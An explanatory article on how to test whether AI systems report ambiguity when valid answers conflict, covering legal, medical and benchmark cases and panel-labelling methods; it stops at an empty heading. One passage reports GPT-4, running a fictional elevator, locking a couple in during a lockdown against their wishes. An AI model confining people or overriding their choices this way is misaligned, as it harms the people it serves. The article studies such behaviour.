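# Testing whether AI systems report ambiguity when valid answers conflict

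## What unresolved ambiguity is, and how it differs from not knowing

Some questions have more than one defensible answer even when everyone involved has all the facts. Doctors, judges, benefits officers and data analysts face such questions in their work, and the answer they choose can change what happens to a patient or claimant. People now put many of these questions to large language models such as ChatGPT. A model's reply can make clear that competent people would disagree, or it can present one answer as though it were the only one. Researchers have begun to test which of these a given system does.

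An insurance dispute in Alabama shows the difference. James Snell, a landscaper, sank a trampoline into a family's backyard, which meant digging a pit, draining it and building retaining walls with a wooden cap. A girl later fell and struck her face on the wood, her father sued, and Snell's insurer refused to defend him. The policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping" but did not define the word. The trial court ruled that its everyday meaning did not include installing a trampoline, according to Judge Branch's opinion for a federal appeals court in *Snell versus United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024).

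Judge Kevin Newsom, who joined Branch's opinion, wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping". He found no single criterion in dictionaries. If landscaping has to be natural, walkways and accent lights don't count. If it has to be for looks, neither does regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and had thought of as landscaping. Photographs of Snell's pit inclined him against calling it landscaping, though he couldn't say why. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. The reply began, "Yes, installing an in-ground trampoline can be considered a part of landscaping", and gave reasons only for that side. Google's Bard, given the same question, returned two definitions. The answer is yes under the broad one (any change to the visible features of land) and no under the narrow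 one (planting and tending vegetation). On the policy wording alone, the insurer has to defend Snell only if the answer is yes. Both products are long out of date, but a test has to detect the difference between their two replies.

A case has unresolved ambiguity when two or more conflicting answers remain valid after one applies all the available facts and rules. An answer is valid if competent judges accept it as defensible on those facts and rules, whether or not they prefer it. A reading is a defensible interpretation of the question, rule or evidence. Ambiguity is decision-changing when two readings lead to different decisions. A flag is any output that tells the user that more than one valid answer exists. A silent commitment is a single answer to an ambiguous case with no flag. ChatGPT's reply was therefore a silent commitment, and Bard's contained a flag.

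The words "all the available facts and rules" matter in Snell's case. He lost his appeal, although the court never settled what "landscaping" means. Alabama law makes an insurance application part of the policy, and on his application Snell had ticked "No" to a question about constructing recreational equipment. Branch treated "landscaping" as ambiguous, read it in Snell's favour, and still found no cover. The application form therefore settled the coverage case without answering the question the clerk typed. A test maker who copies out the policy wording but omits the form has written a different case, because it lacks the answer that decided coverage.

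### Four states that resemble it

Unresolved ambiguity is most often confused with lack of knowledge. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked 28 models questions about Australian clinical rules, first without the text of the governing rule and then with it. One question concerned a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong without the text, 25 of them by giving the earlier rule, and all 28 got it right with the text. The question had one valid answer throughout, so a system that lacks the rule should say so or look it up. Supplying the rule is also a rough check for ambiguity, because it fixes a lack of knowledge but doesn't resolve ambiguity. For example, Epstein includes five immunisation questions on which the guideline contains no directive, so giving a model the guideline can't supply one.

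Ambiguity and not knowing can overlap. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still produce several valid answers. Ignorance can also hide ambiguity. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the number of correct answers a question has from the number a particular model can produce, and a model that can produce only one has no ambiguity to report. Both that paper and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) propose treating ambiguity as relative to the model. That may well suit a developer deciding what a model should ask next, but it would make a test of disclosure circular, because a system that couldn't see the second reading would count as facing no ambiguity and would pass. The test needs a standard outside the system, which is why the definition above refers to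 competent judges.

Missing details are different, because the user could supply them. For a suspected stroke, US protocols start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding so that clot-dissolving treatment can begin, whereas French and Korean pathways emphasise early MRI to help find the cause and predict the outcome. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, wrote 30 patient descriptions for which a US guideline and a foreign one conflict, and gave them to three models from 2024 and 2025 without naming a guideline. Each model's answers matched the US guideline in 27 of the 30. For most doctors, knowing the country would settle which guideline applies, so a good response is to ask for it or to give the answer for each country. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues,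 2026) also distinguishes underspecified questions, which a clarification can repair, from ambiguity that belongs to the task itself and remains after any clarification.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A committee writing the stroke protocol for a new hospital, free to follow either school, could answer every question about its circumstances and still have two defensible options. If a test allows no follow-up questions, the system can at best flag missing details. A sensible convention is to count information as "available" if the user could supply it when asked.

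Chance in future outcomes looks like ambiguity because two things are possible. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the example of a fair coin, for which no extra context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. That is the one valid answer, and a good response states it. Once the coin lands, everyone can see the result, but no later event will reveal whether the trampoline was landscaping.

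Much of the technical literature calls uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would reduce it and aleatoric if not. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore includes both coin flips and questions with several correct answers. Tomov and colleagues illustrate the latter with diabetes. A model asked which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks should answer insulin, but a model asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes could correctly name metformin, sulfonylureas or DPP-4 inhibitors. The shared label suits their purposes because neither kind of spread reflects a defect in the model. It is too coarse for disclosure, because someone facing a gamble needs to know the odds, while someone facing two valid treatments needs to know what they are and how they differ.

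In a factual conflict, two sources disagree because one is wrong or out of date. Epstein's answer key contained an example. For a teenager who has had one episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease, a 2017 review recommended preventive treatment for 10 years or until age 21. The Australian guideline changed the 10 years to 5 in its 2020 edition. The key still had the old figure, so the benchmark marked 19 models wrong for giving the current one, until Epstein corrected the key. A good response gives the current rule and perhaps mentions that some sources still give the older one, but it would be misleading to present the two as equally valid opinions.

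Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, include this distinction in a typology of disagreements between web sources. Whether fasting benefits people with diabetes is contested, but the fifth season of *Prison Break* has a known release date, and any source that gives a different one is mistaken. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) turns the types into instructions for a model, which should present the perspectives on contested questions neutrally, attribute them to their sources, and correct false claims in cases of misinformation. Cattan and colleagues' collection contains 458 queries, of which *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) counts 115 with conflicting opinions or research outcomes, 62 with outdated information and only 5 with misinformation. Those proportions reflect how the collection was put together and are little guide to how common each type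 is among everyday questions.

Conflicting guidelines need the same care. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes an automated logical comparison of recommendations on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes and kidney disease. The comparison found 2,442 pairs that conflict only in particular circumstances and 37 that contradict each other outright. For a patient with both chronic kidney disease and low blood pressure, one recommendation aims to protect the kidneys over the long term and the other to keep blood pressure safe now. Neither is factually wrong, so a good response explains the trade-off instead of looking for an error in one of the sources.

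### Calibration, judgement distributions and entropy

Calibration, one of three ideas that testers borrow from statistics, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose that in each of 100 insurance disputes a system gives a 70% probability that the court will order the insurer to pay. If the courts order payment in about 70 of them, the system is calibrated at that level. If they order it in only 50, the system is overconfident. Measuring calibration requires outcomes to count, such as these court orders. The question of what "landscaping" means has no such outcome, so testers usually use a panel of people instead.

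A judgement distribution records the share of a panel of competent judges that chooses each answer. If seven of ten insurance lawyers say that Snell's work was not landscaping and three say that it was, the distribution is 70/30, and a tester can compare a system's stated probabilities with it. Real panels are often much smaller. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines a large dataset in which physicians judge whether AI responses to health questions meet clinical standards. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, with a median of two graders per case. If physicians at large split 70/30 on a case, two picked at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a panel of two would miss the split more often than not. A split also doesn't prove that both answers are valid, which has to be established separately. HealthBench's makers list differences in specialisation,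 risk tolerance and the interpretation of instructions among the causes of disagreement, and sometimes the minority has made a mistake.

Entropy boils a distribution down to one number for how spread out it is. For two answers with shares *p* and 1 − *p*, the formula is

H = −[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0. With two possible answers, a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33, a 70/30 split 0.61, and an even split 0.69, which is the maximum. Tomov and colleagues give the example of naming one princess in *Frozen*. Elsa appears 188 times in their data and Anna 91 times, a 67/33 split with an entropy of 0.63.

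Entropy doesn't show which answer is most common or why the answers are spread out. A system that doesn't know which of two towns someone was born in, and names each half the time, has an entropy of 0.69, as does a panel of experts split evenly between two answers to a hard case. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that the standard way of predicting a model's mistakes would treat spread from an ambiguous question as a sign of likely error. Tomov and colleagues prove that a model's own answer distribution cannot distinguish ambiguity from lack of knowledge.

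### Ambiguity collapse

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines why silently committing to one interpretation might do harm beyond the individual mistake. It uses "ambiguity collapse" to mean that a model picks one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the deliberation and dispute through which people normally fix meanings. The account covers words with several distinct meanings ("harmful" could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm) and words with unclear boundaries ("tall"). It excludes words whose context makes one sense clearly correct.

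They sort the harms into three levels. Process-level harms are what people lose when they don't do the interpreting themselves: deliberation, practice, and a say in what contested terms mean. In a tutorial for a Khan Academy chatbot, for example, the green light in *The Great Gatsby* gets one settled meaning, which leaves the student nothing to interpret.

Output-level harms occur when an answer hides alternatives, puts borderline cases into definite categories, or replaces the user's value judgement with the model's while appearing neutral. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts". A yes-or-no answer about the Bible would hide that it is a borderline case. Similarly, a manager who asks for the most "qualified" applicant may get a name without learning that the word could mean productivity, leadership or fit with the team.

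Ecosystem-level harms build up over many such answers. If a model labels posts as "toxic" and researchers then treat the labels as ground truth, one reading of the word becomes the default. Models that all resolve a term the same way displace the other readings, and models that resolve it differently for different groups cause people to misunderstand each other. Over time, people may also become less able to tolerate open questions.

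Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that humans and institutions constantly rule out interpretations. They think models differ because one system's tendencies apply at enormous scale, because users tend to treat the output as final, and because there is usually no identifiable author or appeal. That is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and gives illustrations without measuring how often any of the harms occurs. Flagging ambiguity also does not address the three levels equally. It repairs the output by giving the user the missing alternative, but a student who reads two ready-made interpretations of the green light has still not worked one out.

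The trampoline is one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' case studies. They argue that asking a model whether Snell's work was landscaping presupposes that one correct answer exists and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics of AI in the courts point to unreliable outputs to challenge the assumption that a model can supply the answer, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues challenge the assumption that there is only one. This seems to be the most durable part of their argument, since making models more accurate does not address it.

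Their reading of the case is a little harsh. They call ChatGPT's reply an unqualified conclusion, but the reply said "can be considered", which is a faint hedge, though it did not mention the rival reading. Newsom also published every question and answer, advised others to vary their prompts and query several models, and proposed the outputs as one aid among several, alongside dictionaries, so the deliberation they fear losing did take place, in public. The worry applies more strongly to a claims handler who types the question once and acts on the result.

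### Why a single answer is often right

Courts have to rule and doctors have to order a scan even when the question is contested. A system that answered every such question with a list of options would leave the decision to someone who may be less able to make it. Bard's reply about the trampoline ended by saying the matter was one of opinion, with "no right or wrong answer". That reports the ambiguity, but it is nearly useless to an insurer that must accept or refuse a claim. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that models must often select one interpretation to be useful, and they are concerned about collapse only where it leads to one of the harms they list.

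Experts sometimes decline to choose. *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair* compares recommendations drafted by a language model with those of an expert panel. Where the evidence was of very low certainty, the model tended to produce conditional recommendations, while the panel stayed neutral. The model's drafts may still have been good advice, because a surgeon has to pick an operation anyway. But a surgeon who saw only the draft would not learn that the panel had looked at similar evidence and declined to recommend anything.

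A system can report ambiguity and still recommend a course of action. "Start with CT, unless your hospital follows a French protocol, in which case MRI comes first" is a usable instruction with one extra clause. "Probably not covered, on the everyday meaning of the word, though a court could reasonably read it more widely and reach the opposite result" gives a claims handler both a view and a warning. A test for unresolved ambiguity should pass both answers, however firm their recommendations, and fail the same recommendations without the clause that gives the other answer, because it tests whether the system discloses the ambiguity.

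## Deciding which cases have more than one valid answer

Before a test begins, its maker has to record which cases are ambiguous and which answers to each are valid. This record is the reference label, and mistakes in it distort the results. If the maker labels a case with one valid answer as ambiguous, a system that gives that answer will fail for not reporting ambiguity. If the maker labels an ambiguous case as having only one valid answer, the test will penalise a system for mentioning a second valid answer.

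Test makers have three main ways to label cases. They can look for an authority that has openly declined to decide the question, write cases around a clause that supports two readings, or put each case to a panel of judges. These methods have different weaknesses, so it helps to use more than one.

### Authorities that decline to decide

The simplest evidence of ambiguity is a statement by the body responsible for a rule that it takes no position. For example, the expert panel on parastomal hernia repair stayed neutral where the evidence was very weak. Epstein's immunisation questions for which the guideline gives no directive come close to this. Anyone can check a label based on such evidence by reading the text, and the label does not depend on the test maker's opinion.

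Explicit neutrality is stronger evidence than silence that a question has more than one valid answer, because a committee that says it recommends neither option has considered the question, while one that writes nothing may have overlooked it or thought the answer too obvious to print. But a committee that declines to choose between two operations hasn't said that both suit a frail patient, so the test maker still has to establish which answers are valid in the case at hand. Another rule may settle the matter, as Snell's application form did in the trampoline dispute. Committees also revise their guidelines, so a label needs a date and a note of the edition it relies on. The larger problem is that few authorities announce what they have left open.

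### Cases built around an ambiguous clause

Ambiguous clauses are much easier to find. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) searched the written policies behind τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers. It checked whether each clause covers the situation, deals with edge cases, and combines clearly with the other clauses, and whether it rests on an unwritten assumption.

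The airline policy fails the third question. One sentence reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and another lets every customer, including those in basic economy, change cabin without changing flights. Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a different flight. On one reading, the agent can upgrade the ticket to economy and then change the flight, because the ticket is no longer basic economy. On the other, the restriction still applies after the upgrade, and the agent has to refuse. The test maker therefore knows both readings, and the decision each leads to, before anyone answers. To create a matching settled case, the test maker can add one sentence, such as a rule that a ticket sold as basic economy keeps its restrictions after an upgrade.

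Real disputes can also show which kinds of wording cause trouble. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Hall and Paschal on prediction markets, where people bet on events and the wording of a contract decides who gets paid. A language model scored contracts for clarity against a hand-built checklist. Given one contract that later ended in dispute and one that didn't, the disputed one could be identified from the scores roughly 75% of the time. Dong and colleagues generate cases more directly, by giving a model two policies on the same subject and asking it for a situation that complies with one and breaks the other. This pushes the model towards the details on which the policies differ.

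With this route, the person who writes the case usually also decides that both readings are defensible, and an ingenious reader can find a second meaning in almost any sentence. Cao asks whether a competent human agent could defensibly make the same decision, and concedes that the answer is partly subjective. A test maker can find out whether competent people accept both readings only by asking some of them. A gap in the wording can also have no effect. Cao found two such gaps in the retail policy, but the retailer's software blocks further changes once an agent has modified an order, so the agent can never act on the second reading.

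### Asking a panel for every acceptable answer

Most panels use forced choice, in which each judge picks one answer and the test maker counts the votes. This method can miss ambiguity entirely. If ten insurance lawyers all think that Snell's work was not landscaping, but eight of them would accept the opposite view as defensible, the vote is unanimous and the case looks settled. The test maker has to ask judges which answers they would accept, because validity depends on that.

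Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare forced choice with response sets, in which each judge marks every answer that could reasonably apply. Their own subject is how to choose a language model to replace human raters, for example in deciding whether a comment is toxic, but the problem is the same. They illustrate it with an item for which 30% of raters consider both Yes and No reasonable and, when forced to choose, are equally likely to pick either. Suppose that another 20% accept only Yes and 50% accept only No. Forced choice then gives

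Yes: 20% + 15% = 35%

No: 50% + 15% = 65%

In the response sets, 50% of raters accept Yes and 80% accept No. These shares add up to 130% because 30% of raters accept both.

The 35/65 split does not determine the response sets. It would be the same if 35% of raters accepted only Yes and 65% only No, or if every rater accepted both and 35% happened to pick Yes. Guerdan and colleagues prove, for their model of how raters choose, that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task offers a separate option for every combination of answers. A yes-or-no question needs one more option, for example a "Maybe" that raters must choose whenever both answers are reasonable. Three possible treatments have seven combinations (2³ − 1) and four have fifteen, so when a question has more than two possible answers, it is simpler to let raters tick all that apply.

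To see how much this matters in practice, they compared eight commercial language models as raters on 11 tasks. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice. When the models were scored against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's consistency with the human decisions was 30% worse. The models also differed in how they rated items when they considered two ratings reasonable. When a model had given a summary the negative rating for fluency, the estimated probability that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

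Guerdan and colleagues calculated the human response sets in that comparison under a range of assumptions, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The 30% is therefore a result for plausible hypothetical raters, and the size of the effect with real ones is still unknown. The proof doesn't depend on the assumed values. The experiments also suggest that anyone who already has forced-choice data doesn't need to collect response sets for every item, since collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items recovered most of the benefit. Using those 100 items to correct the rest assumes that raters choose between valid answers in the same way throughout a task, so the correction is unreliable for labelling individual cases.

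Response sets require more work from judges, and some judges will tick an extra answer out of politeness or caution. Asking for a short reason with each tick should discourage that. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable standard for these reasons. It counts an interpretation as reasonable if the interpretation relies on the rule's text, has legal or practical support, and contains no contradictions.

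The test maker also has to decide what share of judges must accept an answer before it counts as valid. In the Yes/No example, a threshold of 50% makes both answers valid, while a threshold of 60% leaves only No, so the case counts as settled. No formula gives the right threshold. It seems best to publish the share of judges who accepted each answer, check whether the results change at nearby thresholds, and leave cases close to the threshold out of the main score.

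Even panels larger than HealthBench's typical two graders can miss a minority reading. If 30% of competent judges prefer a reading, a forced-choice panel of three will miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), a panel of five 17% of the time, and a panel of ten 3%. Response sets help because judges can report a reading that they don't hold themselves. But one dissenting judge isn't enough to call a case ambiguous. If each judge makes a careless mistake on 5% of cases, a panel of ten will contain at least one mistake on 40% of the settled cases. A larger panel also doesn't help if all the judges share a background. Ten neurologists trained in the US might all choose CT as a stroke patient's first scan, and none might think to tick MRI.

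### Putting a number on disagreement

Scoring each case makes it easier to see where a panel disagrees most. Dong and colleagues propose a score called DELTA for rules that permit or prohibit things. They ask each judge whether the policy permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A judge who answers yes and then no gives the case a 1, no and then yes gives it a 0, and no to both gives it 0.5. Their example is a policy that students cannot use AI for their homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself on course material. The policy doesn't prohibit that, but it doesn't clearly permit it either.

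They treat each of these numbers as the probability that the judge would rule in favour. Let *m* be the mean over the panel, and draw two rulings independently. The chance that the first is in favour and the second against is *m*(1 − *m*). The reverse order has the same chance, so the two conflict with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). That probability is at most one half, which it reaches when *m* = 0.5. Doubling it gives a disagreement score between 0 and 1:

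*d* = 4*m*(1 − *m*)

The score is the sum of two parts. Write *x* for one judge's number. That judge's own doubt is *x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 for a judge who is certain and 0.25 for one at 0.5. The mean of *x*² over the panel equals *m*² + *s*², where *s*² is the variance between judges, so the mean of *x*(1 − *x*) is *m* − *m*² − *s*². Rearranging and multiplying by 4 gives

4*m*(1 − *m*) = 4 × [mean of *x*(1 − *x*)] + 4*s*²

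The first term is doubt within judges and the second is disagreement between them.

Take five judges with the numbers 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.7, so the score is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. Only the fourth judge is in doubt, which contributes 4 × 0.25 ÷ 5 = 0.20. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09 three times, 0.04 and 0.49, which add up to 0.80. The variance is therefore 0.16, and disagreement between judges contributes 0.64. Other panels of five divide differently:

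| Judgements | Mean | Total | Within judges | Between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The panel of five undecided judges and the panel split two against two both score the maximum, but a test maker should treat them differently. When every judge is undecided, the case may lack a detail or the rule may not cover it. When confident judges contradict each other, they are more likely to be reading the rule differently. Keeping the raw answers also helps, because a judge who thinks the policy both permits and prohibits the case also gets 0.5, even though that answer suggests contradictory clauses rather than a gap.

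DELTA doesn't replace response sets. A lawyer who thinks a policy permits something, but would accept the opposite ruling as defensible, is still recorded as a 1, and a panel of such lawyers gets a DELTA score of 0. Dong and colleagues also designed the score to compare policies on the same cases with the same judges, so there is no universal value above which a case is ambiguous. They average it over cases to rate a policy, but a reference label requires the score for each case. A policy average of 0.42 could come from one case at 0.84 and another at 0.

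He et al. use entropy instead. They ask a set of "reasonable interpreters" whether a response complies with a rule, then calculate the entropy of the shares giving each verdict. With two possible verdicts, the results are close to DELTA's. A 70/30 split has a DELTA score of 0.84 and an entropy of 0.88, using base-2 logarithms so that the maximum is 1. Entropy works unchanged with three or more answers, while DELTA separates doubt from disagreement, but the choice between them matters much less than the choice of judges.

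### Language models as stand-in judges

Human panels are slow and expensive, so both groups also used language models as judges. Dong and colleagues used GPT-5 to invent about 30 people with a stake in the policy, in opposed pairs such as a university administrator and a student activist. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a paragraph about each person's values and then answered the questions as that person.

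They checked the method against human judgments in one field, university rules on speech about harm or violence. They wrote 20 policies, from vague statements about a welcoming environment to something like the legal test for incitement, and paraphrased 20 real campus controversies as cases. For each policy, 30 US adults, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and Independents, judged all 20 cases. The policy rankings from simulated and human scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

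With this moderate match, the simulated judges could help a test maker choose which policies to send to a human panel, but the match is too weak to rely on them for labels. The comparison also ranks whole policies, so it doesn't show whether the simulated judges disagreed about the same cases as the people. And the people were members of the public, whereas a test of legal or medical answers needs judges competent in the field.

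Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is worked still less well, even when the prompt told it to imagine situations in which people might disagree. On 20 artificial policies whose tone hid how much people would disagree about them, direct ratings nearly reversed the intended order, while simulated DELTA recovered the intended order. But Dong and colleagues designed that set to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and they didn't test it on people.

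He et al. gave a panel of five open models 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The panel judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Some of this disagreement is probably model error, since a single dissent was enough to count.

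They then had a model rewrite five of the rules to reduce disagreement, this time among 12 styles of legal interpretation that they prompted a single model to follow. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Its entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when the new wording only forbade responses to promote or condone them. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a soup recipe would satisfy the new rule and fail the original, because it neither condones torture nor opposes it. Test makers who clarify a clause to create a settled control case can easily change the rule in the same way.

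### When disagreement is a mistake

All these measures count disagreement, but some of the judges may simply be wrong because they are tired, misread the facts or remember an old rule. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) is useful here because it recorded the reasons of examiners grading the Thai bar examination. Three trained examiners scored the same 15 essay answers out of 10, each with the question, a model answer and the official grading rules. They gave one of the essays scores of 1, 7 and 8.

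The candidate reached the right conclusions in a dispute over a company's change of directors. The model answer relied on an exception for people who act in good faith, in section 1023/1 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code. The candidate argued from good faith but cited the general rule in section 1023 and never named the exception. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning. The rules don't cover a correct answer that omits a decisive citation. Examiner A treated the omission as fatal, while B and C thought the substance was there.

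The examiners agreed that the conclusions were correct but differed over how much the missing citation mattered, so their disagreement doesn't look like carelessness. Three of the 15 essays had the same omission, and A gave them 1, 1 and 2 while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. On the other 12, A averaged 5.5, B 6.25 and C 6.1, so A generally marks a little more harshly, but not by five points. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.36 for all 15 essays and 0.73 without those three.

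Still, only one examiner held the strict reading, and it is hard to tell a minority view from a personal quirk on a panel of three. Akarajaradwong and colleagues regard both readings as legitimate. The examiners gave scores and comments, but not response sets. If B and C had said whether they would accept a score of 1 as defensible, we would be much closer to an answer. A second panel would help too. Akarajaradwong and colleagues recall that in 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two independent committees, and one committee rejected roughly half the papers the other accepted. Relabelling a sample of cases with new judges would show how much the labels depend on who is on the panel.

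Written reasons are the best way to find errors. If A's comments had shown that A overlooked a paragraph or relied on a repealed section, the test maker could have discarded the score. Reasons would also show when one side relied on an outdated source, as in the question about acute rheumatic fever. They can't show which of two sound readings is better, but the test maker doesn't need to know that to assign a reference label.

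Added context resolves disagreements caused by missing details, such as a stroke patient's country. In the Thai case, the examiners already had the whole essay, so only a new grading rule could have helped. Two studies that Dong and colleagues summarise suggest that the remedy should fit the cause. Chen and Zhang (2023) reduced individual judges' uncertainty by adding context, and reduced disagreement between judges by having them deliberate. Applying one remedy to everything tended to reduce one problem but worsen the other. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked people to judge whether one statement follows from another, and for many pairs of statements, disagreement persisted with added context and more judgements.

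Adjudication, in which a senior judge resolves a disagreement, helps correct errors but can erase real ambiguity. A chief examiner might rule that examiners should deduct two points for a missing citation. That would settle later cases, but it wouldn't prove that A had misread the earlier rules. Akarajaradwong and colleagues held no calibration session, in which the examiners would have agreed on a standard beforehand, because it would have removed the differences they wanted to measure. For the same reason, judges on a labelling panel should answer independently and write down their reasons before any discussion. An adjudicator can then remove answers that rest on a factual or legal error and keep the others, even those that most of the panel opposes. If an authority later issues a new rule, the test maker should add it to the case and relabel the case.

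The Thai study also gives a reason not to leave this work to models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 language models score the same essays. On the three disputed essays, 22 of the models averaged at least 5, close to B's and C's scores, and none consistently scored in A's range. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, giving two of the essays 1 and 0.5 but the third 5.5. A panel drawn from these models would probably have missed the strict reading. Choosing the model that agrees best with the human average wouldn't fix this, because B and C are two of the three humans in that average.

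### Answer keys that accept one reading

Many benchmarks record a single correct answer for each case without checking whether there are others. Cao audited one such benchmark, τ²-bench, in which an agent passes a task if its actions leave the database in the state specified in the answer key. Cao examined four attempts by each of three models at 50 airline tasks, and judged that ambiguous clauses affected seven of the tasks. GPT-5 passed 32% of its attempts at those seven and 64.5% at the rest. For Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, the gap was about 5 percentage points.

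One of the seven concerns a delayed flight. The policy allows the agent to offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Under the key, the change is optional. In one attempt, GPT-5 treated it as a condition, so it changed the customer's flights and then issued a certificate for $150, the amount in the key. The attempt failed because the key did not include the flight change.

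Two other tasks depend on whether a customer who upgrades from basic economy can then change flights. The answer key for one requires the agent to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, and the key for the other requires it to refuse. The company Sierra revised both tasks in 2026 without changing the policy. One simulated customer now asks for the upgrade, and the other refuses to accept one. Cao objects that the keys still rely on opposite readings of the same clause. That criticism fits the original pair better than the revised one, since refusing to change the flight of a customer who won't upgrade is correct on both readings. That task now has only one valid answer, but the policy is still ambiguous for anyone writing a new task.

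Ambiguity doesn't explain every failure on the seven tasks. Several of Kimi's attempts ended in repeated software errors, and Mistral sometimes stated a restriction correctly and then broke it. Seven tasks are also too few to estimate GPT-5's gap precisely. But the attempt with the $150 certificate is hard to explain without ambiguity.

Cao recommends that benchmark makers audit their policies before they write answer keys, report affected tasks separately, and accept every valid outcome where the policy leaves a question open. Accepting both outcomes would have been fair to GPT-5, but it isn't enough to test disclosure, because an agent could follow either reading, never mention the other, and still pass. The labels for a disclosure test have to list the readings as well as the outcomes, so a grader can check whether the agent told the customer about the reading it didn't follow.

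## Measuring how often a different reading changes the decision

A case can have several valid readings and still come out the same way under all of them. In Snell's dispute, "landscaping" remained ambiguous, but his application form ruled out cover on either meaning. Once a test maker has listed the valid readings of each case, the next thing to measure is how often the choice between them changes the decision. The procedure has four steps:

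1. List the valid readings of the case.
2. Fix everything else, including the facts, the other rules, the date and the set of possible decisions.
3. Work out the decision under each reading.
4. Record whether any two of the decisions differ.

Suppose that a council pays a heating grant to pensioners who "live alone", and that a claimant's son sleeps at her home three nights a week. Ten benefits officers agree that three readings are defensible. Asked which they would apply themselves, they split as follows:

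| Reading of "lives alone" | Weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has the home as a main address | 0.5 | Approve |
| Nobody else sleeps there most nights | 0.3 | Approve |
| Nobody else regularly sleeps there | 0.2 | Deny |

The decisions differ, so the test maker records a change. If the son stayed only at Christmas, all three readings would lead to approval, and the same ambiguous phrase would not affect the decision.

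A test can easily change more than the reading by accident. He et al. describe a dialogue in which GPT-4 ran an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and the model locked them in to keep them safe. After being told that time had passed, it let them out on the grounds that longer confinement might do more harm than good. The model may have read "harm" differently the second time, but the facts had also changed, so the two decisions don't show what effect the reading had. A proper comparison would state both readings of "harm" at the same point in the story.

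For a short rule, a person can work out the decisions by hand. A language model is faster for hundreds of cases, but the prompt has to spell out the reading to apply. Naming a style of legal interpretation, as He and colleagues did, is not specific enough here, because two styles can produce the same reading of "lives alone".

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks an open question into smaller choices that a user can change one at a time. For each choice, a checking model tries to find a second plausible result that differs substantially from the listed one. If it finds one, the instruction was too vague. The reading that the son "doesn't really live there" would fail this check because two officers could apply it and reach opposite decisions.

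Researchers can also skip the list and have many people apply the same rule to the same facts. The Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote code to issue mock speeding tickets from an hour of recorded driving. Programs may issue different numbers of tickets because the programmers read the law differently or because the code has a bug, so researchers also need to collect the programmers' reasons.

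### Turning the records into a rate

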